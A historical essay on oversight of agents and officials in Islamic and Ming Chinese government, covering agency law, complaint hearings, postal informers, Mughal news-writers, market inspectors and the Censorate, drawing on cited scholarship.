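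Under the Majalla, the Ottoman code of Hanafi law from the 1870s, an agent who sells below a price fixed by his principal makes a provisional sale, which the principal can approve or reject. If the principal set no price, the agent may sell for whatever he thinks fit. This rule follows Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, but his two chief pupils and the other schools required the agent to sell at close to the market price. Abu Hanifa was stricter about buying. Hanafi jurists explained that an agent might buy something for himself, regret it, and then claim that he had bought it for his principal.

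The principal's biggest difficulty was proof. When goods disappeared, a judge would generally accept the agent's sworn word unless the principal could show that the agent was at fault, and a merchant who had stayed at home seldom could. Jurists recognised this problem with craftsmen, who worked on customers' goods out of sight. The Maliki school made a dyer pay for lost cloth unless he proved the loss was not his fault. Supporters of such rules quoted a saying attributed to the caliph Ali that nothing else would keep people honest.

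### From the orphan's guardian to the governor

The Quran tells the guardians of orphans to hand over the property in front of witnesses when the children are old enough to manage it. A rich guardian should take nothing for his work, and a poor one may take what is reasonable. Fadel (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in Classical Islamic Law Systems*, treats this as early jurists' model case. The jurists extended the guardian's duties to agents and business partners, then to public officials, and eventually to anyone who had effective control over another person and so had to use that power for that person's benefit.

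Umar, the second caliph (634–644), reportedly said that his relation to the public treasury was that of a guardian to an orphan's property. Later jurists turned the comparison into a maxim that a ruler's acts towards his subjects are valid only if they serve the subjects' welfare. An official also had to keep to the terms of his appointment, as Fadel explains elsewhere. In principle, then, a governor had no power to give public land to his brother, even if nobody had forbidden it.

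Al-Mawardi, a judge in Baghdad who died in 1058, set out what this meant in practice in his *Ordinances of Government*. If a tax collector takes 15 dirhams where the law allows 10, the taxpayer can demand 5 back. The collector must repay the money if he kept it, and the treasury must repay it if he sent it there. A subject can also claim land that officials seized or a stipend they failed to pay.

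But subjects could not dismiss the governor the way a merchant could dismiss his agent. Some jurists regarded the caliph as the *wakil* of the whole community, according to Tillier (2021), but they let a very small number of notables choose him on its behalf. Ordinary subjects were more like orphans, who had rights against their guardian but needed a judge to enforce them.

It was also hard to prove that a governor had broken his trust. According to historians writing much later, Umar used a cruder method, recording what his governors owned when he appointed them and later taking half of whatever they had gained. This required no proof of any particular theft, but it took half of what an honest governor had earned from trade and let a corrupt one keep half of what he had stolen.

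### Hearings on complaints against officials

*Mazalim* means "wrongs", and came to refer to the hearings at which a ruler or his deputy dealt with them. Al-Mawardi traced these hearings to the Umayyad caliphs, who ruled from 661 to 750. Brown (2026), in *Justice and Islamic Law*, dates them to the early years of the next dynasty, the Abbasids. Most petitioners complained about the government, but some complained about private individuals.

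*A Translation of al-Māwardī's Chapter on the Maẓālim Tribunal* (2025), an appendix to Brown's book, gives the fullest known description of how a maẓālim hearing ought to work. The magistrate should announce a day for it and be easy to reach. Five groups must attend: guards to control the powerful, judges, jurists to advise on hard points, secretaries, and witnesses to certify the rulings. Besides hearing complaints, the magistrate enforced judgments when ordinary judges were too weak to do so, and he helped the market inspectors when an offender was too powerful for them.

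Al-Mawardi wanted him to review the conduct of governors regularly, and to check tax collectors and government clerks, without waiting for a complaint. The same office was therefore supposed to do both police-patrol oversight, through these reviews, and fire-alarm oversight, through complaints. If a powerful private person had seized someone's land, however, the victim had to come forward.

Ordinary judges were poorly equipped for such cases, because their procedure protected defendants. A claimant had to produce witnesses of good character, and a farmer might not find two respectable men willing to testify against the governor. Al-Mawardi listed ten differences between the two offices, and others appear elsewhere in his chapter. The main ones are these:

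| Matter | Ordinary judge | *Mazalim* magistrate |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Hears only those of good standing | May hear doubtful ones and make them swear |
| Order of proof | Waits for the claimant to bring evidence | May call and question witnesses first |
| Timing | Must rule when a party asks him to | May go on investigating |
| Mediation | Needs the consent of both sides | May impose it |
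| Land seized by the state | Normally needs witnesses | May rely on government records alone |
| Pressure on the parties | Very limited | May threaten them and detain a suspected liar |

Under the rule on records, a written record could be enough to decide a case. A man from Yemen told the Umayyad caliph Umar II (717–720) that an earlier caliph, al-Walid, had seized his land. Umar sent for the register of state lands and found the seizure recorded there, so no witness had to risk accusing a caliph's family. He had the entry struck out and returned the man's land, with double the revenue.

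Al-Mawardi wrote that these powers did not let the magistrate give a ruling that a judge could not. Some magistrates convicted people based on their handwriting, but he reports that most jurists allowed them to use a document only to frighten its writer into telling the truth. Brown argues that the magistrate stayed within Islamic law and got his freedom by choosing whichever school's rules of evidence suited the case. He could choose rules that permitted torture. Many jurists distrusted the hearings because they came under the ruler's executive authority, and methods that could make a governor confess to theft could also force false confessions from the poor.

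### When the ruler was the defendant

The most famous of al-Mawardi's stories is about the caliph al-Ma'mun, who reigned from 813 to 833. A widow in rags told him that someone had taken her land. He told her to come back on Sunday with her opponent. When he asked who it was, she pointed to his son al-Abbas, who was sitting beside him. Al-Ma'mun had another official try the case in front of him. The woman began to shout, and a chamberlain told her to be quiet. The caliph told him to leave her alone, because truth had made her speak and falsehood had silenced his son, and he ordered the land returned.

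Al-Mawardi thought both the procedure and the result were right. A father may not rule in his son's favour, so al-Ma'mun needed someone else to hear the case, but only al-Ma'mun could make al-Abbas obey. The story may not be true. Tillier (2014) notes in *Judicial Authority and Qāḍīs' Autonomy under the Abbasids* that tales of rulers who submitted entirely to the law became a political model in the literature of the time.

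Another of his cases is easier to believe because it is less flattering. Some people from near Basra brought a claim over land against the caliph al-Mahdi (775–785). Neither he nor his son al-Hadi gave it up, and al-Hadi's brother, Harun al-Rashid, also refused when they tried again. Harun's vizier, Ja'far, who was in charge of the *mazalim* hearings, then bought the land from him for 20,000 dirhams and gave it to the claimants. Al-Mawardi suspected that Harun had arranged this to avoid admitting that his father and brother had done wrong.

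Rank could also distort a case in the claimant's favour. At one of al-Hadi's hearings, Umara ibn Hamza, a senior official, was standing in the place of honour beside the caliph when a man accused him of taking his land. Al-Hadi told Umara to sit with his accuser. Umara said that the man could have the land, even if it was Umara's own, because he would not give up his place beside the caliph for it. The man got the land without anyone establishing who owned it.

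Hanafi jurists held that a ruler with no superior could not suffer the punishments that God had laid down for offences such as adultery, because he was the one who had to order them. In theory he was still liable for other people's property and for killing. But a claimant would have had to win before a judge whom the ruler had appointed and, as Tillier points out in *Courts*, could dismiss at any moment.

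The hearings also depended on who held them. Al-Muhtadi, who became caliph in 869, abolished a surcharge on taxpayers at one session, although an official warned him that this would cost the treasury twelve million dirhams a year. He said he would right a wrong even if it ruined the treasury. Turkish soldiers killed him in 870, less than a year into his reign, and al-Mawardi names him as the last caliph to hear complaints in person. Others held the hearings after him. In 918 the mother of the caliph al-Muqtadir appointed her stewardess, Thumal, to do so. When a vizier presided, people had to bring him their complaints about his own friends.

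Governors held hearings too. Ahmad ibn Tulun, who went to Egypt as governor in 868 and soon ruled it almost independently, heard complaints twice a week. According to Brown, the Abbasid government used provincial hearings to assert its authority, and governors breaking away from it did the same. *Qāḍīs and the political use of the maẓālim jurisdiction under the ʿAbbāsids* (2009) adds that judges also had to appear at these hearings, and describes the judges as both instruments and victims of state violence.

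*The Contribution of Early Islamic Rulers to Adjudication* argues that the hearings let ordinary people complain about the ruling elite and contributed importantly to political and economic stability. That is plausible, especially for abuses by minor officials whom the ruler had no reason to protect. But the evidence is largely stories and treatises. Nobody knows how many petitioners came to Baghdad, how many won, or what happened to them when they went home.

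### The postmaster of Khurasan

A complaint could take months to reach the capital, if it arrived at all. The caliphs also had the *barid*, a government post that carried their orders to the provinces and brought back reports. *Al-Barīd* (Silverstein 2009) describes the mid-ninth-century post as a well-coordinated network of routes and relay stations, with local postal chiefs under a postmaster-general. The caliph paid for all of it, so a provincial postal chief did not depend on the governor for his salary or his direct channel to the capital. He did, however, live in the governor's city, within reach of the governor's soldiers.

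The caliph al-Mansur (754–775) reportedly said that he needed four honest men: a judge, a chief of police, a tax collector, and a postmaster to tell him the truth about the other three. His postmasters reported grain prices as well as what governors and judges had done. When a price changed, al-Mansur wrote to ask why. A governor could intimidate people who might complain about him, but he would have found it harder to hide grain prices.

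In 821 the caliph al-Ma'mun made Tahir ibn al-Husayn governor of Khurasan, a huge eastern province. Tahir was the general who had won him the throne in a civil war. In the autumn of 822, at Friday prayers in the city of Marv, Tahir left the caliph's name out of the sermon, which Encyclopaedia Iranica calls equivalent to open revolt. The postmaster, Kulthum ibn Thabit, was in the congregation.

Kulthum expected to die for reporting the sermon. According to *The History of al-Tabari*, he went home, washed himself as people wash a corpse, took off his black official robes and wrote to the caliph. Tahir sent for him that afternoon but collapsed and died before he could do anything to him. Tahir's son Talha then asked Kulthum whether he had reported the sermon. When Kulthum said he had, Talha gave him a present of money and told him to report the death as well. In Baghdad, al-Ma'mun read the first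 letter and ordered the minister who had vouched for Tahir to fetch him. The letter reporting Tahir's death arrived that night.

The story of the washing comes from Kulthum himself, who had every reason to make himself look brave. The revolt is better attested, because some of Tahir's coins from this period also omit the caliph's name. Some later writers suspected that the caliph's minister had Tahir poisoned. If so, the court must already have distrusted him. In any version, the post served its purpose, because a man whom Tahir could have killed reported the revolt to a caliph more than a thousand miles away. Al-Ma'mun nevertheless let Talha succeed his father, and the family governed Khurasan until 873.

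Alp Arslan, the Seljuk sultan from 1063 to 1072, had no such reporters. When asked why, he said that his friends would trust in their own loyalty and not bother to bribe them, while his enemies would. He would then hear only good of his enemies and bad of his friends, and eventually he would believe it. His vizier, who recorded the answer, thought that a king needed informers anyway, as long as they were beyond suspicion and the king paid them himself.

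### Several reporters in one province

The Mughal emperors of India tried to reduce this risk by using several reporters at once. Akbar put a recorder of events in every province in 1580, according to the introduction to *Maasir-i-Alamgiri*, a history of the emperor Aurangzeb's reign. By the seventeenth century there were four kinds of reporter. The official news-writer attended the governor's public audiences and wrote down what happened. Another writer, who worked only in certain places, probably served partly as a check on him. A secret writer sent reports without telling the local authorities, who often did not know his name, and spies brought news by word of mouth. A superintendent at court received the reports and passed them on unopened to the vizier for the emperor. He also protected the men who wrote them, for example by trying to get a governor punished for having a news-writer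 beaten.

If a governor has an even chance of winning over each of the four reporters, and they decide independently, he will silence all of them only one time in sixteen. Parallel reports also put pressure on the reporters, because each could expose what another left out. A Persian manual for Mughal officials advised the news-writer to tell the truth, since the emperor might hear it from somebody else and punish him for omitting it.

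This works only if the reporters are independent of the governor and of each other. In many provinces, the official news-writer was also the paymaster of the governor's troops, so he was reporting on an administration in which he held a post. It is also unclear how much he could hide from the governor. Banglapedia's *Waqianavis* states both that he shared the contents of his newsletter with the governor before sending it and that he was under orders not to show it to him. Perhaps he ignored those orders. A reporter who suspected that his colleagues had agreed to keep quiet would also take a serious risk by being the only one to write the truth.

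The manual shows how ordinary collusion had become. It advised the military commander of a district to win over the local news-writers and spies so that their reports would help his career, and a new governor to find a friend at court who would speak to the emperor for him in return for presents. It advised a news-writer who discovered forbidden activities in a great officer's part of town to warn the officer first, because reporting them would disgrace the officer and hiding them would ruin the writer. If the emperor later heard of the activities from someone else, the writer could say that he had already told those responsible to stop.

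Nobles also paid agents to send them newsletters from the imperial court and from one another's courts. Faruqui, in *The hidden newsroom of Aurangzeb's court*, found that two sets of newsletters with different items sometimes survive for the same day, and suggests that some nobles hired more than one team to avoid depending on a single source. Honest writers at the same court could evidently choose different things to report, so an emperor who found something in only one of his own reports could not assume that the other writer had been bribed.

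The emperors dismissed governors and tax collectors when complaints reached them. But several also issued orders abolishing illegal taxes that their predecessors had already abolished. Shah Jahan, who reigned from 1628 to 1658, had a reputation for protecting peasants from greedy officials, but soon after his reign officials were widely collecting more than fifty of these taxes.

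## The muhtasib, the market inspector of Islamic cities

The *muhtasib* mainly supervised traders, craftsmen and public behaviour, and officials were only a small part of his work. Muslim rulers used complaint hearings and news-writers to find out what their officials were doing. The *muhtasib*'s title is related to *hisba*, the duty to command right and forbid wrong, which jurists took from the Quran. On an ordinary day he or his assistants might test a grocer's scales, clear benches from a street and chase young men away from the women's baths.

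*The Book of the Islamic Market Inspector* (al-Shayzari, 1999), R. P. Buckley's translation of a twelfth-century manual, describes the officials the muhtasib did deal with. Al-Shayzari wanted him to attend judges' sessions and restrain any judge who cursed a litigant or ruled in anger. He should examine muezzins on the times of prayer and stop those who did not know them from giving the call. He should also visit governors and princes, but only to remind them politely to treat their subjects justly.

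In one of the manual's stories, a muhtasib whom the caliph al-Mustazhir (1094–1118) had appointed in Baghdad found the chief judge hearing cases in a mosque. He objected that litigants brought in dirt, noise and babies who urinated on the mats. Men like the two of them were the salt of the town, he said, and "if the salt becomes corrupted, who will restore it?" The judge got up and never held court in the mosque again. This success was modest, since it changed only where that judge sat, and Buckley adds that mosques remained the usual place for judges' courts. Under many dynasties the judge also controlled the market inspectorate and could appoint anyone he liked to it, so the judge a muhtasib criticised might be his own employer.

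### From market officer to religious office

Early reports name a man and a woman whom Muhammad put in charge of the market in Medina. For more than a century afterwards, holders of this post were called "market officers", and they were so minor that Buckley finds only five mentioned for the whole Umayyad period. They probably dealt mostly with weights and measures. After the Abbasids seized power in 750, a surviving Umayyad founded a new state in Spain and brought the office there. In the ninth century, market inspectors in the Islamic west were still concerned mostly with weights, measures and scales, which suggests that the original eastern office had also been largely secular.

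In the east, the Abbasids replaced the market officer with the muhtasib, who also enforced religious duties and public morals. Buckley dates the first holders of the title to the reign of al-Mansur (754–775), while Hamdani (2008), in *The Muhtasib as Guardian of Public Morality in the Medieval Islamic City*, dates the change to a religious office to the late ninth century. The title may therefore be older than the office's religious status. Holding the title did not guarantee good behaviour. Al-Mansur appointed Yahya ibn Zakariya muhtasib of Baghdad in 774 and had him executed the same year for urging the people to revolt.

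Under the Fatimids, who ruled Egypt from 969, the muhtasib became a high-ranking dignitary. One who was appointed in 1024 received a cloak, a judge's golden turban and a golden sword, and rode away on a horse with a golden saddle. Some held so many other posts that they cannot have inspected many shops. The historian S. D. Goitein noticed that the muhtasib hardly appears in the many letters and contracts that survive from Cairo in this period. Assistants evidently did most of the inspecting. The manuals are therefore better evidence of what a muhtasib was supposed to do than of what he did, although chronicles confirm some of it. In 970, the muhtasib beat twenty-one millers and paraded them around the town.

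### The appointed inspector and the private believer

Every Muslim had a duty to forbid wrong, but the muhtasib did so as an official. Al-Mawardi, the Baghdad judge who described the hearings on complaints, listed nine differences between the muhtasib and a believer who acted on his own. Most of them concern obligation and force. A volunteer could stop when he had other things to do, but the muhtasib had to look for open wrongs and answer anyone who asked for help. Unlike a volunteer, he could hire assistants, draw pay from the treasury and punish offenders. He could also use his own judgement about customary matters, such as how far a shop bench might stick out into the street, but not about religious law.

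The muhtasib could impose discretionary punishments, from a reprimand to a flogging, without waiting for a judge. He could impose the fixed penalties of Islamic law only after a judge had decided the case. A Chinese censor who discovered an offence had to report it and wait for the emperor, whereas a muhtasib could make a dishonest baker ride backwards on a donkey the same day, wearing a tall cap that otherwise hung outside the muhtasib's booth as a warning to others. Quick punishment suited small frauds, but it also gave the muhtasib an opportunity to take bribes in return for leniency.

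The theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) gave the private believer much more scope. He described five steps for anyone who saw a wrong:

1. Tell the offender that the act is forbidden, since he may not know.
2. Urge him gently to stop.
3. Rebuke him harshly, for example by calling him a fool with no fear of God.
4. Remove the wrong by force, as by pouring away wine or returning stolen clothes.
5. Threaten him with a beating, and give him one if he persists.

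Each step was allowed only if the gentler ones had failed, and only with the least force that would work. No one was to drag a man out by the beard if he could lead him out by the hand. Anyone who smashed a wine jar when he could easily have emptied it had to compensate the owner for the jar.

Al-Ghazali thought that the first four steps needed no permission from the ruler. Some jurists feared that the fifth would end with two armed crowds fighting in the street. He admitted the danger but found it more logical to let people act. However, he allowed only the first two steps against the ruler, because force would bring disorder. He permitted harsh words if only the speaker would suffer for them.

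His favourite examples went further than his rules. Al-Nuri, a holy man, once came across a boat carrying thirty jars of wine for the caliph al-Mu'tadid (r. 892–902) and broke all but one with an oar. The caliph asked who had made him a muhtasib. Al-Nuri answered that it was the One who had made al-Mu'tadid a ruler. He explained that he had spared the last jar because he had begun to feel proud of himself. Al-Mu'tadid let him go, but al-Nuri moved to Basra and stayed there until the caliph died. Such a man had no salary or promotion to lose, but a government could hardly rely on finding enough men like him.

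### The rule against spying

Al-Ghazali also limited which wrongs anyone could act on. The wrong had to be happening at the time and be apparent without prying, and the schools of law had to agree that it was wrong. A man who had been drinking the day before was therefore safe from *hisba*. Music loud enough to hear from the street justified entering a house, but music heard only by listening at the wall did not. Two respectable witnesses who came forward unasked could also justify entry. The muhtasib could not ask a disreputable man to show what he had under his robe, but he could act if the cloth was thin enough to show the shape of a lute.

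The usual authority for the rule was a story about the caliph Umar, who climbed onto a man's roof, entered his house and caught him doing something forbidden. The man replied that he had sinned once but Umar had sinned three times, by prying, by not using the door and by coming in without a greeting. Umar asked him to repent and left him alone.

The rule protected ordinary people from a powerful inspector, but it also made *hisba* a poor way of supervising officials. The muhtasib could not act against a judge who had taken a bribe at home a month earlier, because the offence was both hidden and finished. Al-Mawardi also said that the muhtasib should not punish on suspicion, whereas Song censors could accuse officials on the basis of rumour.

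Markets needed a looser standard for inspection, because fraud works only if buyers cannot see it. Al-Shayzari told the muhtasib to employ scouts and to check merchants' small weights without warning. He does not explain how this fits with the ban on prying. Presumably a trader who offered goods to the public opened his goods and scales to inspection.

### Testing weights and goods

The units were confusing. The *ratl*, the common unit of weight, was 144 dirhams in Egypt, 600 in Damascus and 864 in Homs, so a *ratl* of meat weighed six times as much in Homs as in Egypt. Merchants also had many ways to cheat. One weighing gold might hold a hand in front of his face and blow gently on the pan. Another stuck wax under the pan that held the silver and gained one or two barley grains on every dirham, roughly 2 to 3 per cent, since a dirham in Syria weighed sixty grains. Traders who used real grains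 as tiny weights sometimes soaked them in oil, pushed the ends of needles inside and dried them in the shade until they looked normal again.

Al-Shayzari wanted merchants to use iron weights, tested against a standard set. If they had only stone, which chips, the muhtasib should test the weights, have them bound in leather and stamp them. He should then check them again later, because a merchant might replace them with wooden copies. For testing measures of volume, al-Shayzari recommended small seeds of even size, such as mustard, which would reveal whether someone had poured gypsum into the bottom to make the measure smaller. Fatimid Cairo kept its official standards in a government building, outside traders' control, and only that building was allowed to sell weights and scales. The muhtasib summoned merchants there to have their equipment checked, and anyone whose scales failed had to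 buy new ones.

The muhtasib checked that roast lamb was properly cooked by weighing each carcass before and after roasting. He wrote the first weight in his register. Properly cooked meat should have lost a third of its weight, so a carcass that went in at 30 *ratls* had to come out at 20. If it was heavier, it went back in the oven. He also had to look for bits of iron or lead hidden in the meat. Some roasters evaded these checks by slaughtering many lambs and bringing him only a few.

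Makers of *harisa*, a wheat and meat porridge, would take meat out of the pot overnight and reuse it the next day. The muhtasib's assistant therefore watched the meat go in, closed the pot with the muhtasib's seal, and returned early in the morning to break the seal. Perfumers sold dyed strips of chicken breast as saffron threads. Unlike real saffron, the strips shrank in vinegar.

Al-Shayzari's manual leaves out the less familiar frauds because he was afraid that dishonest people would learn them from it. He hoped that anyone who found a certain book about faking perfumes would burn it. But an inspector who had only this manual would not have known how to detect the frauds it left out.

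### Experts from the trades

The muhtasib could appoint an *arif*, literally "one who knows", for each craft to help with matters that required knowledge of the trade. The arif was a practising member of the trade with a good reputation, who watched his colleagues and reported on their methods, supplies and current prices. Al-Shayzari mentions such experts in nine trades, including butchers, dyers and surgeons. He thought there were too many kinds of sweets, for example, for any outsider to know how much starch or almond belonged in each. Sausages were easier to judge before frying, so the expert had to be present when the makers mixed in the onions and spices.

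The expert knew the trade because he worked in it, which also gave him a conflict of interest. He might go easy on friends and relatives, or use his position against competitors. In Fatimid Egypt, the expert for the bakers owned a bread shop, and a rival was selling more cheaply. He set two of the muhtasib's men on the rival, and they fined him. The rival appealed to the chief judge, who was visiting the mosque at about that time. The muhtasib protested that the expert alone was responsible. The judge dismissed the expert and fined him the same amount.

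The muhtasib's defence may well have been true. He had appointed the expert because he could not judge bakers himself, so he would have struggled to notice when the expert misjudged one. Someone outside the market administration corrected the misjudgment, after a victim who knew what had happened got the chance to speak to him. If the expert had instead let a friend sell adulterated flour, nobody would have had the same reason to complain. Al-Shayzari relied on character and dismissal, and told the muhtasib to get rid of any assistant who accepted a bribe or a gift. He did not suggest using two experts, or one who had retired from the trade.

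### Buying the post

Al-Ghazali tells of an old man who got scraps for his cat every day from the butcher next door. One day he saw the butcher do something wrong. He went home and got rid of the cat before going back to rebuke the butcher. The butcher said he would give him no more scraps, and the old man replied that he no longer needed them.

Few muhtasibs were so careful. In 931 a man in Baghdad forged a prophecy that helped a politician become vizier. His reward was the post of muhtasib at a hundred dinars a month, a salary he bargained up to two hundred. Al-Mawardi complained in the next century that rulers were giving the job to contemptible people.

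In Mamluk Egypt (1250–1517), the muhtasib answered to the sultan as well as to legal doctrine, as Stilt (2011) explains in *Islamic Law in Action*. Stilt (2006), in *Recognizing the Individual*, adds that how a man obtained the post influenced what he did in it. By the early sixteenth century, men were buying the post. Islahi (2009), in *Works on market supervision and shar'iyah governance*, reports from chroniclers of the period that the buyers recovered their money through illegal demands on merchants and favoured offenders who paid bribes.

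Selling the post also affected who got it. Suppose the lawful income is 800 dinars a year. An honest candidate cannot offer more than that without losing money, but someone who expects to extort another 400 from the merchants can offer 1,000 and still keep 200. If the sultan sells to the highest bidder, he appoints the extortioner and receives half of the extorted money in advance, so he has little reason to listen to merchants who complain. To collect the extra 400, the new muhtasib has to find bakers who sell underweight loaves or threaten honest ones.

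The Ottomans, who conquered Egypt in 1517, formalized the link between inspection and revenue by leasing the office out a year at a time. The holder needed the approval of a judge, the grand vizier or the provincial governor, and received his certificate only after paying for the right to collect. According to Islahi, he then levied market dues, taxes on certain imports and a daily tax on shopkeepers, which supported him and his staff. None of this was bribery, but a holder with only a year to earn back his payment had good reason to concentrate on collecting and little reason to start an inspection that might make the market more honest after he had left.

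The Ottoman system can be defended because it put the rules in writing. From about 1500, under Sultan Bayezid II, the government issued market regulations that listed prices, permitted profit margins, penalties and dues. A customer who knew the official price of bread could recognise an overcharge without an inspector's help, and a shopkeeper could tell a lawful tax from an invented one. Both Islahi and Ateş, in *A Pioneering Institution for Ombudsman*, say that the office regained its prestige under the Ottomans. Neither offers figures on what buyers paid or how often loaves were underweight, so the protection is plausible but unproven. Price lists could also create a new opportunity for corruption, since an inspector could take bribes to let sellers ignore them.

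Al-Shayzari forbade the muhtasib to set prices, because Muhammad had refused to, but inspectors sometimes set them when food was short. Earlier attempts to control prices had mixed results. In 1024 a muhtasib in Egypt ordered bakers to sell five *ratls* of coarse bread, or four of fine, for a dirham. The millers and bakers locked their doors, the shortage got worse, and he lost his post the same day. Another muhtasib closed about 150 granaries to control sales, but reopened them after the caliph accused him of starving the people. He then fixed the prices of grain and bread, and conditions reportedly improved a little.

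## The Censorate under the Ming, 1368 to 1644

Qin Gui had taken over the Song Censorate by controlling its members' rewards. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, removed the danger of another such chief councillor by abolishing the post. In 1380 he executed the senior councillor, Hu Weiyong, for plotting to overthrow him, and dissolved the Secretariat through which councillors had run the government. He later prescribed death for anyone who proposed restoring the post.

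In the same year the emperor removed the heads of the Censorate, which left its junior censors without a leader. *The Ming Dynasty* (Hucker, 1978) describes how he rebuilt it. In 1382 he grouped the censors into twelve circuits named after the provinces, and in 1383 he gave them chiefs again. The chiefs managed the censors as staff, but each censor answered directly to the emperor for his inspections and accusations. The Tang censor Xiao Zhizhong had claimed this independence as a tradition in 704, and the Ming founder made it part of the Censorate's design.

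### Junior officials with large powers

The number of circuits eventually settled at thirteen. The online dictionary Zdic lists 110 investigating censors at full strength, with seven to eleven in each circuit. The investigating censors held the seventh of the nine ranks, like county magistrates, while the two censors-in-chief held the second.

The Ming also kept the supervising secretaries, who under the Tang had reviewed edicts in the Chancellery. The Chancellery no longer existed, so they formed six separate offices, one for each ministry. Their chiefs also held the seventh rank, and the rest were half a grade lower. They could still return a mistaken edict, and they corrected errors in papers on their way to the ministries. *明代の六科給事中の任用について* (Shiroi Takashi 城井隆志, 1987) notes that they could comment on any part of government, not only their own ministry's business. By the 1620s, according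 to *Blood and History in China* (Dardess, 2002), the censors and supervising secretaries together made up a corps of about 170 "speaking officials".

Supervising secretaries could expose an omission in the Censorate's reports, but only the emperor could punish it. In 1516, for example, the supervising secretary Wang Kuang and his colleagues objected to the conduct of Guo Xun, the military commander in the far south. The Censorate left their objection out of its report to the emperor on the matter, and Wang accused it of protecting Guo. The emperor agreed that the omission deserved investigation, but then pardoned everyone involved.

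### A year in the provinces

An investigating censor was most powerful during a one-year tour as a regional inspector. Chen Guoping (陈国平, 2022) collects the rules for these tours in *明代监察系统内部监察制度析论*. The rules were especially detailed by the 1530s and show how a tour was supposed to go.

The Censorate proposed a censor, and the emperor made the choice. The censor then collected a seal and a time-limited warrant, both of which passed through the supervising secretaries' offices. Academia Sinica's *Detailed Warrant* describes a warrant from 1652, eight years after the Ming lost Beijing, for an inspector going to Jiangxi. It stated the reasons for his appointment and had a registration number, which officials checked when he arrived to guard against forgery.

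Once in the province, the inspector acted in the emperor's place. He decided small matters on the spot and referred large ones to the throne. He searched government files for delays and mistakes, heard lawsuits, reviewed prisoners and checked the granaries. He also decided which officials to recommend for promotion and which to impeach. Twelve rules that the emperor approved in 1530 required him, among other things, to visit places diligently, hear cases himself, avoid luxury and forbid flattery.

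A form introduced in 1534 listed what a regional inspector had to report at the end of his year. He had to name the officials he had recommended, admonished, impeached or put on trial, and account for grain and money, criminal cases, schools, dykes, city walls, and help for orphans and old people. The provincial surveillance office, a permanent body for justice and inspection, reported on him every quarter. It had to state where he had gone and when he had come back, whether he had brought too many attendants, soldiers and horses, and whether the counties had been made to give him banquets.

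On his return he handed in the warrant for cancellation, and the heads of the Censorate evaluated him. They checked whether he had finished the cases assigned to him and kept to his time limit. If they found him competent, he went back to his normal duties. If not, they asked the emperor to dismiss him.

Recommendations were the weak point, because an inspector lost nothing by making them and gained friends. In 1538 the emperor complained that inspectors and governors were recommending dozens of people at a time. The supervising secretaries were supposed to report any inspector who recommended officials but impeached none.

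### Kneeling to a junior

The Han dynasty's low-ranking inspectors sometimes could not make anyone obey them, but under the Ming, officials deferred to inspectors too much. Hu Shining, a censor-in-chief in the reign of the Jiajing emperor (1521–1566), described how provincial officials behaved in front of an inspector. Prefects stayed on their knees throughout an interview. The heads of the provincial government, who far outranked the inspector, stood in line and bowed until their heads reached their knees. They waited at his gate every day and delivered their own letters to him. When he judged a case or graded an official, they agreed with him, since anyone who disagreed could expect a few damaging words in his personnel file.

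The officials who were supposed to report on the inspector's banquets were among those who bowed to him. In 1527 and again in 1548, the court told the surveillance offices that they could and should impeach inspectors who misbehaved. Chen finds very few such impeachments after the middle of the dynasty. Accusing an inspector was still risky for these officials because he wrote the evaluations that decided their careers.

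Inspectors dealt with provincial governors on more equal terms. The governors were originally officials sent from the capital to coordinate a province's affairs, and some stayed for ten years or more. From 1453 they regularly held Censorate titles as well, so the court was again turning supervisors into governors, as the Han had done, but this time it kept sending inspectors to watch them. Rules of 1532 divided the work. In a famine, the governor distributed relief, and the inspector could not take part but could impeach him for doing it badly. The governor or the general reported a victory, and the inspector only verified who deserved credit. An inspector who had helped run the relief or announce the victory would later have had to judge his own work.

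Inspectors often ignored the division. Liu Tai, the inspector in Liaodong, in the north-east, reported a victory himself, and Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful minister of the 1570s, reprimanded him for it. Liu responded by impeaching Zhang, accusing him of behaving like a dictator. The emperor ordered a hundred strokes and exile for Liu. Zhang made a show of pleading for him, and Liu only lost his post, but Zhang eventually had him exiled anyway.

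### Five traits of a censor

Liu's career fits a general description of Chinese censors that *Heard on the Wind* (Guy, 2021) takes from Hucker and extends. Hucker found four traits. Censors had high prestige, because people saw them as fearless defenders of the principles on which the state rested. They chose their own subjects and evidence and wrote directly to the emperor, so no superior could block a report. They were fairly young and junior, because older men might love their positions more than their principles, as Bai Juyi had argued under the Tang. Finally, nobody was a censor for life. Censors moved between the Censorate and ordinary offices, which presumably helped them understand what they were inspecting, but also meant that a censor might later have to work under someone he had accused.

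Guy adds that no law protected censors from retaliation or from the kind of charges they brought against others. Emperors could dismiss a censor for speaking out, though doing so made them look bad.

Ming emperors did much worse. The founder so disliked the ancient philosopher Mencius, who had told ministers to correct their rulers, that he had eighty-five passages cut from the school edition of Mencius's works. In 1519 a crowd of officials protested against one of the Zhengde emperor's military excursions. He made 107 of them kneel outside the palace gate for five days and had 146 flogged, eleven of whom died. A few men defied an emperor and survived. When the Zhengde emperor wanted to travel beyond the Great Wall, the censor Zhang Qin bolted the frontier gate, stood in front of it with a sword and turned the imperial party back. Hucker also quotes the historian Lo Jung-pang, who objected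 that such scenes had given readers a caricature of Ming government, since most emperors worked with their ministers most of the time.

### Supervisors who watched each other

The Ming founder said that the censors of the Yuan, the Mongol dynasty he had overthrown, had used the law to settle private grudges. They had ruined each other's relatives and friends, he said, like snakes and scorpions stinging one another, until they were all destroyed. He nevertheless wanted his own supervisors to keep each other in check. Under his regulations of 1371, the heads of the Censorate, the investigating censors and the provincial surveillance officials were to impeach each other for misconduct. They had to give specific facts, and anyone who made a false accusation out of malice could be punished.

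The checks also covered routine paperwork. Censors of the Guangxi circuit inspected the supervising secretaries' files, and censors of the Henan circuit inspected the files of the Censorate's own heads. The supervising secretaries, in turn, tracked whether the Censorate handled its business on time.

The surviving cases suggest that these checks were lopsided. In the tables of Ming impeachments that Chen takes from another scholar, only 5 of the 357 cases brought by censors involved supervising secretaries, while 102 of the 287 brought by supervising secretaries involved the Censorate or officials attached to it. Within the Censorate, senior officers accused censors 12 times, and all the accused were punished. Censors could legally accuse senior officers and did so 19 times, but only 9 of those accusations led directly to punishment.

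Making accusations compulsory did not help. From 1527, after each six-yearly review of officials in the capital, censors and supervising secretaries each had to denounce any members of the other group whom the review had missed. Some used this to take revenge, while others named somebody just to meet the requirement. The emperor ended the practice in 1538. It had the same defect as the Song quotas, and the targets could also accuse their accusers in return.

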